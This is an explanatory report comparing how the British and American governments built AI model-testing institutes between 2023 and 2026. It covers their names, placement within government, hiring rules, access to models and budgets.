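# How quickly governments built technical AI safety capacity, 2023 to 2026

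## What governments set out to build, and how to measure its speed

Technical AI safety capacity is a government's own ability to test advanced AI models, interpret the results and act on them. It depends on staff, money, computing power and access to the models. The United Kingdom and the United States created units for this work in 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counted similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, by November 2026.

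The British effort started from almost nothing. In the spring of 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took on the work, employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience in the field and had paused his doctorate to join in April. The source is the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), in which its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, described what he found when he arrived in June. He repeated this account in May 2024, in the fourth progress report of the AI Safety Institute (2024), which the task force had become. Hogarth counted only one department, though it was the one whose ministers answered to Parliament for the task force. He also had some reason to pick a low baseline, since he was reporting on his own first eleven weeks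 as chair.

UK ministers first planned a taskforce to develop "sovereign" national AI capabilities and encourage wide adoption, not a testing body. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a government press release of 24 April 2023, promised money for infrastructure and public service procurement around foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce and wanted the first public service pilots within six months. They treated safety mainly as a quality of the systems the country would adopt. By September, Hogarth was describing the mission as building a research team to evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. In November, DSIT turned that team into a permanent institute and left the adoption work to other parts of the department.

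### The names of the two bodies

Both bodies have changed their names more than once. AISI is the usual abbreviation for the British one under either of its last two.

| Body | Name | From |
|---|---|---|
| The UK institute | Foundation Model Taskforce | March 2023 (funding: 24 April 2023) |
| | Frontier AI Taskforce | 7 September 2023 |
| | AI Safety Institute (AISI) | 2 November 2023 |
| | AI Security Institute (AISI) | 14 February 2025 |
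| The US center | US AI Safety Institute | 1 November 2023 |
| | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 3 June 2025 |
| | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 |

The prime minister announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, a week before the government published the institute's functions, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on 1 November, during the summit the UK was hosting at Bletchley Park, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023), the Commerce Department agency that houses the US center, also placed the announcement at the summit. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced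 the change to CAISI in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025).

The newest American name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is harder to date exactly. It appears in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, of 12 October 2026. A few weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. That order probably prompted the new name. The six formal tasks on NIST's page of that title repeat Lutnick's list of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

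### Why ministers wanted testers of their own

The fullest statement of the British case is DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the technology secretary presented to Parliament that November. DSIT argued that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most of this work happened inside the companies that built them. No one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. In the first progress report, Hogarth described this as companies "marking their own homework". The companies' safety research also followed no common standard, so a minister could not compare two developers' claims that their models were safe.

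DSIT had two further reasons. Ministers could not write sensible rules for a technology they understood poorly, and some tests require knowledge that governments keep secret. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, for example, a tester has to know which information is dangerous.

The complaint that results cannot be verified supports independent testing, but a private body could in principle do that. ARC Evals, a non-profit that later became METR, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and the task force took it on as a partner. The stronger reasons for a tester inside government are the argument from secrecy and the wish for advice that ministers can get without going through a company or its contractor. Government testers would still depend on developers for access to the models.

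### Frontier models, evaluations and pre-deployment testing

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. In October 2023, GO-Science, the UK's Government Office for Science, defined it similarly, as a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 have long since fallen behind it, so teams that test frontier models have to keep rebuilding their tests. DSIT acknowledged that people dispute the term, and it also allowed the institute to cover narrower systems with a high potential for harm.

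An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In a February paper on its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024) gave the example of how a set of language models handled 101 microbiology questions between 2021 and 2023. The models answered about 5 percent correctly at the start of that period and 60 percent two years later.

A score like that measures knowledge of a subject. It doesn't show whether a malicious beginner could do more harm with the model than with a search engine. To study that, testers compare what people might achieve with the model and with existing tools, which the institute calls a human uplift evaluation. The institute also has experts probe models and try to break their safeguards (red-teaming), and it tests AI agents, which are systems that make plans and use tools such as a web browser with little supervision. Question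 sets are broader and less detailed than these other tests, and are mainly used to identify what the experts should examine more closely. DSIT said explicitly that an evaluation has no pass mark, and the institute declines to call any system "safe".

Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it. If testers find a weakness, the developer can still fix it or hold the model back before anyone outside exploits it. But the developer decides who gets access to the model and for how long.

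### Four things that "capacity" can mean

A government that claims to have built capacity may mean any of four things, which do not all happen at the same time: it has staff and money, it has carried out tests, the findings reach the people who make decisions, or it has the power to act on those findings.

Staff and money are the easiest to count, and the UK institute counted them first. Its main indicator was the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from three to over fifty in the first eleven weeks. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, put the total at 168 in January 2024. This figure does not measure testing, which was just beginning by then. Hogarth reported in the same document that the institute had started testing models from leading companies, and a few days later the institute admitted that it could not evaluate every model released. It chose among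 them by estimated risk, based on rough proxies such as the computing power used in training.

Whether findings reach decision makers depends on lines of communication that outsiders rarely see. One visible example is in the UK, where the AI Security Institute's two directors wrote directly to the prime minister in November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). In the US, an unnamed White House official complained in October 2026 of coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leadership closer to where the White House decides on AI, according to a press report relayed by CNA. This is only one side of a bureaucratic dispute, but it suggests that a unit can test well and still be too far from the people who need its results.

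By design, the UK institute has never had the power to act. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. Three years later, it had a large staff and a record of testing, but still had no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as relying on developers' goodwill.

Events in autumn 2026 showed how far that goodwill could depend on the US government. Press reports in September said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute wrote that month that Anthropic had not let any organisation outside the US use its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that testing of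 the latest generation was under way, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He attributed his confidence to conversations with the Americans. The British government promised stronger protections the same month, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said they included "no new regulatory power", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

A unit without powers can still be effective. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who want the institute to change course, also call it highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. A developer may well give access more readily to a tester who cannot block a launch. But such a tester can only advise, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, saw the institute in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

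In the United States, the power to stop a model lies outside the testing unit. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* explains that the order rested on the Commerce Department's export controls. The US testing center belongs to the same department but works with developers under voluntary agreements. Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Customers had Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to *Fable’s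 Return and Fallout*. A state can therefore stop a model within a day without publishing a test result, and years of testing do not necessarily give it the power to do so.

### Six dates

Comparing how fast governments moved requires events that can be dated in more than one country. Six such events are enough: the decision to create the unit, the appointment of a leader, the first technical hires, the first access to an unreleased model, the first published result, and the first documented effect on a decision. A capacity's lead time is the time from the decision to create the unit to the first usable result.

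The early dates are fairly firm. The decision date is the day a government publicly committed itself. For the UK, that was 24 April 2023, when ministers put £100 million behind a task force they had announced the month before. Hogarth's appointment followed 55 days later, on 18 June. The US made its announcement on 1 November 2023 and named its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, 98 days later, on 7 February 2024 (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). The date for technical hires should be the day the first researchers start work, because governments often announce people before they arrive. Hogarth recalled that he and Rajkumar were first hiring in July 2023, and by 7 September they had a working team.

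Of the things governments set out to build, access to models is where a promise is most easily mistaken for delivery. Developers had committed to giving the British task force early or priority access by the day of Hogarth's appointment, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. On 5 February 2024, 232 days after his appointment, Hogarth reported that pre-deployment testing was under way. Testers may have received a model somewhat earlier, so this is the latest possible date for first access.

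The US center's counterpart is a pair of agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) dates them to 29 August 2024, 302 days after the announcement at Bletchley. The agreements are only promises of access, so comparing their date with the British date for actual testing would make the US center look faster than it was.

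The British lead time was about nine and a half months if the first published result was the microbiology scores of 9 February 2024, or about thirteen months if it was the first results from regular testing, in May 2024. The microbiology scores came from research for the Bletchley summit, and the institute cautioned that its demonstrations there were never meant as robust evaluations. The May results covered models that the public could already use. Both lead times are counted from the decision to build a rather different body, a task force for adoption as much as for safety. Counting from Hogarth's appointment would shorten each by nearly two months.

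A documented effect on a decision is the hardest of the six to find. A government or developer must have publicly recorded that a finding changed something, such as a release date, a safeguard or a rule. The AI Safety Institute keeps the details of its methods confidential and publishes only a selection of its results, so its testing can affect a decision without any public record. The absence of a record is therefore only weak evidence that the testing had no influence.

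Whether thirteen months is fast depends on how much the models change in the meantime. One measure of that change is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take, so a model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. People with "short timelines" think AI that can transform the economy, or automate AI research, is likely within a few years. They will see a year of setting up as a large share of the time available, while people who expect the change to take decades can be more patient.

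## Where the UK and US placed their new units

Both governments placed their testers inside existing bodies instead of creating legally separate ones. The UK put its task force inside DSIT, a policy department, and gave it an outside chair who reported to the prime minister. The US put its institute inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Both units had to follow their host's rules on hiring, pay and purchasing.

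### The British task force

When the UK government appointed Hogarth in June 2023, it said he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. It also promised the task force the same "agility and delegated authority" that the Vaccine Taskforce had. According to British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, the Vaccine Taskforce's authority during the pandemic had meant a ring-fenced budget, fast ministerial approval, influence over several departments at once and permission to spend money under uncertainty.

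The AI task force got less than this. Hogarth called it a start-up in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, but added in a background note that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". As accounting officer, DSIT's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, answered to Parliament for the task force's spending. The Treasury controlled that spending as it did the rest of DSIT's, and the department's usual conflict-of-interest policy covered every appointment.

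The leaders were more unusual than the rules. Hogarth was an investor who joked that he was still learning to "speak 'civil service'", but his director, Ollie Ilott, knew how to get decisions out of Whitehall. Ilott came from Downing Street, where he had run the prime minister's domestic private office, and had led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. The advisory board included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

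When DSIT made the task force permanent in November 2023, it kept Hogarth as chair and the research team as the core of the new institute. Ministers set up the institute without legislation. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a government witness said this was because passing a law takes about a year on average and the next set of models was due within six months.

The AI Security Institute was in effect a directorate of DSIT with a well-known name and a chair from outside, rather than an independent agency, though it still describes itself as "like a startup in the government". The government's online register of organisations listed it as a "sub organisation" of the department. When the new Burnham government disbanded DSIT in July 2026, as Computer Weekly reported, the institute had no separate legal existence to keep it in place, and it moved to the Cabinet Office.

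### The American institute

NIST began in 1901 as the federal government's physical science laboratory and has a 578-acre campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. It develops measurement methods and standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. Since 2017, developers have also voluntarily submitted one kind of AI, facial recognition algorithms, to NIST for testing. NIST ranks the algorithms by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI innovation and trustworthiness* (2025).

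In the US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave this history as her reason for the choice. NIST would lead the institute, which would help the department carry out the duties President Biden had assigned it in an executive order earlier that week. The US therefore started with an existing agency that already had a job, whereas the UK started with a prime minister's project and then placed it in a department.

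NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, planned to staff the institute partly by reassigning employees from teams working on AI in robotics and materials science, and by borrowing experts from other agencies and universities, according to *The Overworked, Underfunded Agency At The Center of Biden's Sweeping AI Plan* (2023), a press article reposted on a blog. She said NIST had enough money for "a lot of hiring", but she hoped to avoid having to "gut" other programs.

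Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, rather than NIST, chose the institute's first director and chief technology officer, as NIST announced in February 2024. She later added more leaders, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion*. The institute also opened an outpost in the San Francisco area, near the companies it was meant to test, as the US Department of Commerce mentioned in May 2024.

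### Who made the decisions

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, a rule the Civil Service Commission enforces. Leading AI specialists were used to starting work about a week after applying. In 2024 DSIT and the institute asked the Commission for more flexibility. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the resulting pilot of "Class Approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people without open competition, within set limits on the type of role and selection method. After monitoring how the institute used these approvals, the Commission raised DSIT's allowance. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists, for example, a research engineer appointed for 24 months.

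The Commission was reporting its own success, but its account also shows the limits of the promise made in 2023. The institute could choose its researchers, but a regulator decided how many it could bring in under this arrangement, which came a year after ministers had advertised the task force's delegated authority.

The American institute worked under federal hiring rules, which make it hard to recruit technical specialists quickly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. Political leaders also kept control over who led the institute, and in April 2026 the White House removed a new director after four days.

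The UK's AI Security Institute could propose higher pay but could not settle it alone. In 2026 it advertised for an *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* to develop "non-standard" rewards, including a technical allowance, and negotiate them with DSIT and other parts of government. The advertisement called this work a top priority for the institute's director and chief technology officer, so pay was evidently still a problem three years after the task force began. In the US, a government-wide cap limited salaries. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that companies often pay new PhDs twice that cap, and senior researchers five times as much or more.

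The British task force made its purchases with DSIT's money and under Treasury controls. It got its first computing power from 10DS, the data science team at No. 10, which was quicker than building its own. The American institute's founding announcement gave it no purchasing powers, and a unit of NIST would ordinarily buy through NIST.

The British institute was set up to share its findings when it was safe to do so, and it still publishes its research while working with the security agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The American center published evaluations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, even though its parent agency, NIST, had long published test results.

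Britain's institute had more direct access to senior officials than its US counterpart. In addition to Hogarth's joint reporting line, it has a chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In an August 2026 job advertisement, the AI Security Institute promised "direct lines to No. 10". The advertisement was meant to attract applicants, but Leung's two jobs make the claim credible.

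The head of the American center originally had to go through NIST and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to reach the president, at least on paper. In about April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to manage the center jointly with him, according to a press report relayed by CNA. By October the administration planned to have three senior officials from the center report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

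### The case for using an existing agency

A new unit inside an existing agency can use that agency's legal authority to start work while legislators argue about the unit's future. NIST can act under provisions of federal law that Congress passed long before anyone proposed an AI safety institute. The Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)* lists several of them. The British task force got the same benefit from DSIT, so this is a reason not to wait for a new statutory body, but not a reason to choose a standards agency over a ministry.

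NIST could also offer laboratories and measurement experts. Locascio's plan to reassign staff drew on that expertise, but every scientist moved to AI safety left another project. Experience with facial recognition or materials science also doesn't necessarily transfer to frontier models. Evaluators can check whether a face recognition algorithm matched a photograph to the right person, but they have no comparable set of correct answers for whether a model would help a novice make a weapon.

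Companies may be more willing to cooperate with an agency that has no power to punish them. Brookings argued that only a government agency could bring all the relevant parties together, and that NIST's facial recognition program was a good precedent for voluntary testing. After a year, the institute's consortium had about 280 members, according to the US Department of Commerce. Interest was wide, though joining a consortium commits a company to much less than handing over an unreleased model.

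NIST also had support in both parties, the policy analyst Dean Ball told Bloomberg Government after the 2024 election. There is some evidence that this helped. When the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, it kept the institute in NIST with much the same tasks, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. But NIST's standing did not make the institute permanent. Three months before the renaming, Brookings had called the institute's position temporary and urged Congress to establish it in law.

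### The case for a distinct unit

Supporters of a distinct unit think ordinary departments are too slow for this work. Their favorite example is the Vaccine Taskforce, which British Progress credits with making quick bets across departmental boundaries. British Progress also wants the government's newest AI taskforce to have the power to direct departments that hold up AI projects. Hogarth hinted at similar frustrations in the AI Safety Institute's fourth progress report in 2024, where he left readers to guess at the "difficulties and bureaucracy" his team had overcome.

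Pay is the strongest practical argument for placing a unit outside the civil service, because even a generous host agency cannot easily exempt one unit from rules that cover all civil servants. To get around those rules, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a National AI Laboratory that the Commerce Department would sponsor and a contractor would run. The US has long used this arrangement, called a federally funded research and development center, for organizations such as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The laboratory could pay more than a federal agency and could promise researchers the freedom to publish their work. The Federation suggested either a prototype with dozens of staff, costing a few tens of millions of dollars a year, or a much larger body. It wanted the center at NIST to remain and oversee the laboratory.

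Building a faster institution takes time. The Federation found that recent centers of this kind took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. A cybersecurity center that NIST sponsors took 17 months to get from the first notice, in April 2013, to the final contract. Even reorganizing existing bodies takes time. When ministers broke up DSIT, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that a new department would need 12 months to get going, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. In 2023, Britain compromised by immediately appointing an outside chair and creating a reporting line to No. 10, without changing the legal form.

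A separate unit can also have a single mission. NIST has many responsibilities, and its parent department exists to promote commerce. The British task force had a similar problem until November 2023, when DSIT removed AI adoption from its responsibilities.

A direct line to the head of government helps findings reach someone who can act on them, but it also gives politicians more opportunity to shape those findings. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that critics of the American arrangement feared officials might soften results to please the technology industry, while others thought closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Politicians could, in principle, also shape the British institute's findings, and its staff have no statutory protection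 against this.

### Proposals to move the American center

By July 2026 some members of Congress were discussing whether the center should leave NIST at all. Transformer described several possible homes:

| Proposed home | Reason or purpose |
|---|---|
| Another Commerce office, or a standalone agency within Commerce | A bill would require a study of the move, together with the center's powers and funding |
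| Commerce, but outside NIST | A draft bill would have the center license and oversee the private organizations that audit AI models |
| Department of Energy | It has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies |
| Department of War | It has expertise in military uses of AI |
| Department of State | It has expertise in international diplomacy |

The general argument for moving the center out of Commerce is that the department's mission of economic growth may conflict with the center's concern for safety. A new office elsewhere in Commerce would not remove that conflict. It makes more sense if the goal is to give the center a role close to regulation, which would fit poorly in its current agency, which is known for voluntary standards. The other three departments have relevant expertise, but each has a mission that could distort the center's priorities. A center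 inside the Department of War, for instance, might find it harder to persuade foreign governments that its tests were impartial.

Representative Jay Obernolte has called for making the center a permanent unit within NIST, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, but he also co-wrote the draft bill that would take it out of NIST, with Representative Lori Trahan. Transformer did not expect any move soon.

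### Did placement cause the difference in results?

By mid-2026 the British institute looked far stronger than its American counterpart. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by the Americans. It also judged that the British institute had more influence across its government than the American one had in Washington. The British institute's start-up design and the American one's placement in NIST may not fully explain the difference.

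The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because both units sat inside existing departments and it can't show whether a standalone agency would have done better. The British unit also had much more money. Transformer put its funding at almost six times the American center's and its staff at more than three times, while the Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British. The estimates probably differ because Transformer added part of a $10 million federal loan to the center's $10 million annual budget. On either estimate, the British institute could be expected to find more vulnerabilities wherever it sat in government. Developers also decide what to include in their documentation, so the American center may have found vulnerabilities that they left out.

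Political backing also differed, and in the US it changed while the center remained part of NIST. The center was publishing evaluations in late 2024, and the administration stopped it in June 2026, so its placement within NIST can't explain the change.

The June 2026 order against Mythos and Fable is better evidence that access matters. The center appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and the center's director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision, as White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders competed for the president's attention. Being part of the department that issued the order evidently did not give the center enough influence. However, an administration that distrusted the center could have ignored it just as easily if the center had reported directly to the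 White House.

A British prime minister usually commands a majority in the House of Commons and can normally secure the budget for a unit they sponsor, while an American president has to get the money from Congress. Direct access to the head of government is therefore more useful in the UK than in the US, and Transformer doubted that the US could simply copy the British model.

The White House has controlled the center more closely since October 2026, which could eventually provide a better test because the reporting line has changed while the annual budget is still $10 million. But other things have changed too. The Associated Press reported in November that staff had left and that the center had no permanent director.

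## How the units were funded

The British institute's budget for the financial year 2025/26 was £66 million, and Congress gave the American center $10 million for fiscal year 2026. Comparing their funding requires care because some British figures cover several years and the American center also received a loan.

### The British budget

Ministers gave the task force £100 million in April 2023. They described the money as initial funding, so it was not an annual budget.

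The next large figure, £240 million, came from the 2025 spending review. DSIT (2025) published a table of its research budgets that October, which shows that the £240 million covers the four financial years from April 2026 to March 2030, at £60 million a year. The £66 million is for the year before, April 2025 to March 2026. A Mint columnist wrote in September 2026 that the institute "got" £240 million in 2025 and had an annual budget of about £66 million, which could suggest that it received both in the same year.

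The 2025 plan was a 9 percent cut, from £66 million to £60 million a year, and inflation will reduce the value of that £60 million further each year. DSIT said the money was meant to maintain current operations, and that its figures were a guide because it might move funds between years. The AI Security Institute was still advertising £66 million per financial year on its website in mid-2026, after the lower figure was due to take effect.

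A new chancellor, John Healey, then promised the institute an additional £120 million on 24 October, four days before the annual Budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury did not say how many years this money would cover, although in the same announcement it spread £23 million for the AI Economics Institute over three years. If the £120 million comes on top of the existing plan, the AI Security Institute would have about £100 million a year over three years, or £120 million a year over two.

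| Sum | Published | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | April 2023 | Initial funding for the task force | Not an annual budget |
| £66 million | October 2025 | 2025/26 | £66 million |
| £240 million | 2025 | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million |
| £120 million, additional | October 2026 | None stated | Unknown |

### The American budget

Congress gave the center $10 million a year for fiscal years 2024 through 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Fiscal year 2024 began in October 2023, before Vice-President Harris announced the institute.

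The first $10 million arrived while Congress was cutting NIST's overall budget by nearly 12 percent, as FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute upgrades to nuclear emergency response* reported. Representatives Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte asked for another $10 million but did not get it. For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million on expanding that work through the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*.

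The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs to help civilian agencies upgrade their technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) reports that the Commerce Department was awarded $10 million for the institute's growth in July 2024, more than eight months after the institute's founding. Stevens called the award a one-time grant and said that AI safety needed consistent appropriations. But five months before the award, GSA had begun requiring agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). If that rule applied to the institute's award, the department has to repay at least $5 million.

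For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked Congress to increase the center's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The existing level was slightly above the $10 million that Congress had specified. The center would use the requested money to lead American testing of commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and to study the most advanced Chinese models. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

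By late November 2026, Congress had provided none of this increase. In May, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that funds NIST by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The equivalent Senate bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion in total for NIST and does not mention the center.

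Fiscal year 2027 began before Congress had passed any of its regular spending bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), and a stopgap law was due to expire on 11 December. Stopgap laws generally hold agencies' funding at the previous year's level. A separate bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center, though the bill's sponsor, Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million.

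### Six times or eight times

Transformer's ratio of almost six to one and the ratio of about eight to one that the Associated Press gave in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) are both roughly right.

£66 million is worth about $88 million at the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (£0.7472 to the dollar). Transformer counted $15 million for the American center in 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of the loan, which it described as split across two years. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million from Congress.

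- With half the loan: $88 million ÷ $15 million = 5.9
- Without the loan: $88 million ÷ $10 million = 8.8

The second result is closer to nine than to eight. The Associated Press may have used the £60 million (about $80 million) planned for 2026/27, which gives a ratio of 8.0. The choice of British financial year changes the ratio by only about a tenth, but leaving out the loan raises it by half.

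The ratio that includes the loan is more useful for estimating what the center could spend in 2026, but the one without it is better for estimating how many staff the center can keep, because the loan runs out and the department may have to repay it. The loan matters little over a longer period, since three years of American appropriations plus the whole loan come to $40 million, less than half of the British budget for 2025/26 alone.

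Neither ratio includes all of the British institute's resources. The institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing power in national supercomputing programs, which are funded separately. The American center can also use NIST's staff and buildings, so a full comparison would need to count these outside resources for both.

### How each government releases money

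The British Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set budgets for day-to-day spending until 2028-29 and for capital investment until 2029-30. DSIT's research money counts as capital, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). Because DSIT listed the institute among its research programs, the institute got a four-year plan, one year longer than the day-to-day budgets. The chancellor can add to such a plan in the annual Budget, as Healey did in 2026.

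The planned spending was not guaranteed. DSIT reserved the right to withdraw money from investments that fell short of its expectations, and ministers abolished the department about nine months after it published the table. The institute's funding seems to have continued after the move to the Cabinet Office, given that the new government soon promised to increase it.

In the US, Congress funds NIST through an annual act, as the House Science Committee (2026) explained in a paper for a budget hearing. The act is often late. Congressional negotiators released their text for fiscal year 2026 in January 2026, more than three months into that fiscal year, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. The bill was late despite broad support. The House passed it by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, as ExecutiveGov's *Senate Passes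 FY 2026 Commerce, Justice & Science Appropriations Bill* reported.

NIST also has to decide what it needs long before the money arrives. In June 2026, while Congress was still working on the 2027 budget, NIST's budget office was looking ahead to its request for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027. If the center's staff had discovered that month that they needed a new kind of test, regular funding for it would have taken at least 15 months to arrive. An emergency appropriation or a transfer within NIST could be faster, but the center would have to persuade someone to make an exception.

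These differences affect who the units can hire. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House in July 2026 that the center needed talented people to come for "tours of duty" and that this required resources. A two-year tour spans at least two American budgets, and Congress may not have passed either when the center makes the offer. A British manager who made the same offer in late 2025 could point to a published budget for the whole period.

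The American center's main financial problem was probably the size of its budget rather than uncertainty about it. Congress gave it $10 million three years in a row, so a cautious manager could have planned on that amount, but it was too small to pay for many specialists and didn't grow as the models improved. The British plan was also flat until October 2026, but much larger.

### The October 2026 package

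The £120 million for the institute was about a fifth of a package worth just over £600 million. The largest item was £165 million for biosecurity, with £100 million to create an AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for better disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. Another £130 million went to cyber defense, including a new center to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The Treasury also put £60 million into a fund that invests in British AI companies and £60 million into buying research from them. Smaller sums went to chip design, regional projects and research on AI's economic effects.

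The British government plans to set up the AI Biosecurity Lab as an independent non-profit organization with public and philanthropic money, according to a government text republished as The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, saw a pattern of Britain forming AI institutions outside existing departments. The lab fits that pattern, but the AI Security Institute has a different legal form and remains inside a department.

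Private companies have promised up to twice as much as the government. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits (prepaid use of its models), and Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind offered research partnerships and said it would seek to provide access to its models.

Credits are worth less to the lab than the same amount of cash, because it cannot pay salaries with them or spend OpenAI's credits on a competitor's model. The credits also cost the companies less than face value if the companies have spare computing power. A lab that builds its methods around two companies' models will find it expensive to switch when the credits run out.

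The dependence is awkward for a government that also tests these companies' products. In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain could not afford "to rely entirely on technology built overseas". Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs and used to be the prime minister's AI adviser, was one of the people who welcomed the lab on the company's behalf. Ministers now have one more reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models they may need to criticize. This does not show that anyone will soften a test result. The credits go to the lab, not to the testers, and a British lab that wants the best available models has to get them from foreign companies whether it pays or not.

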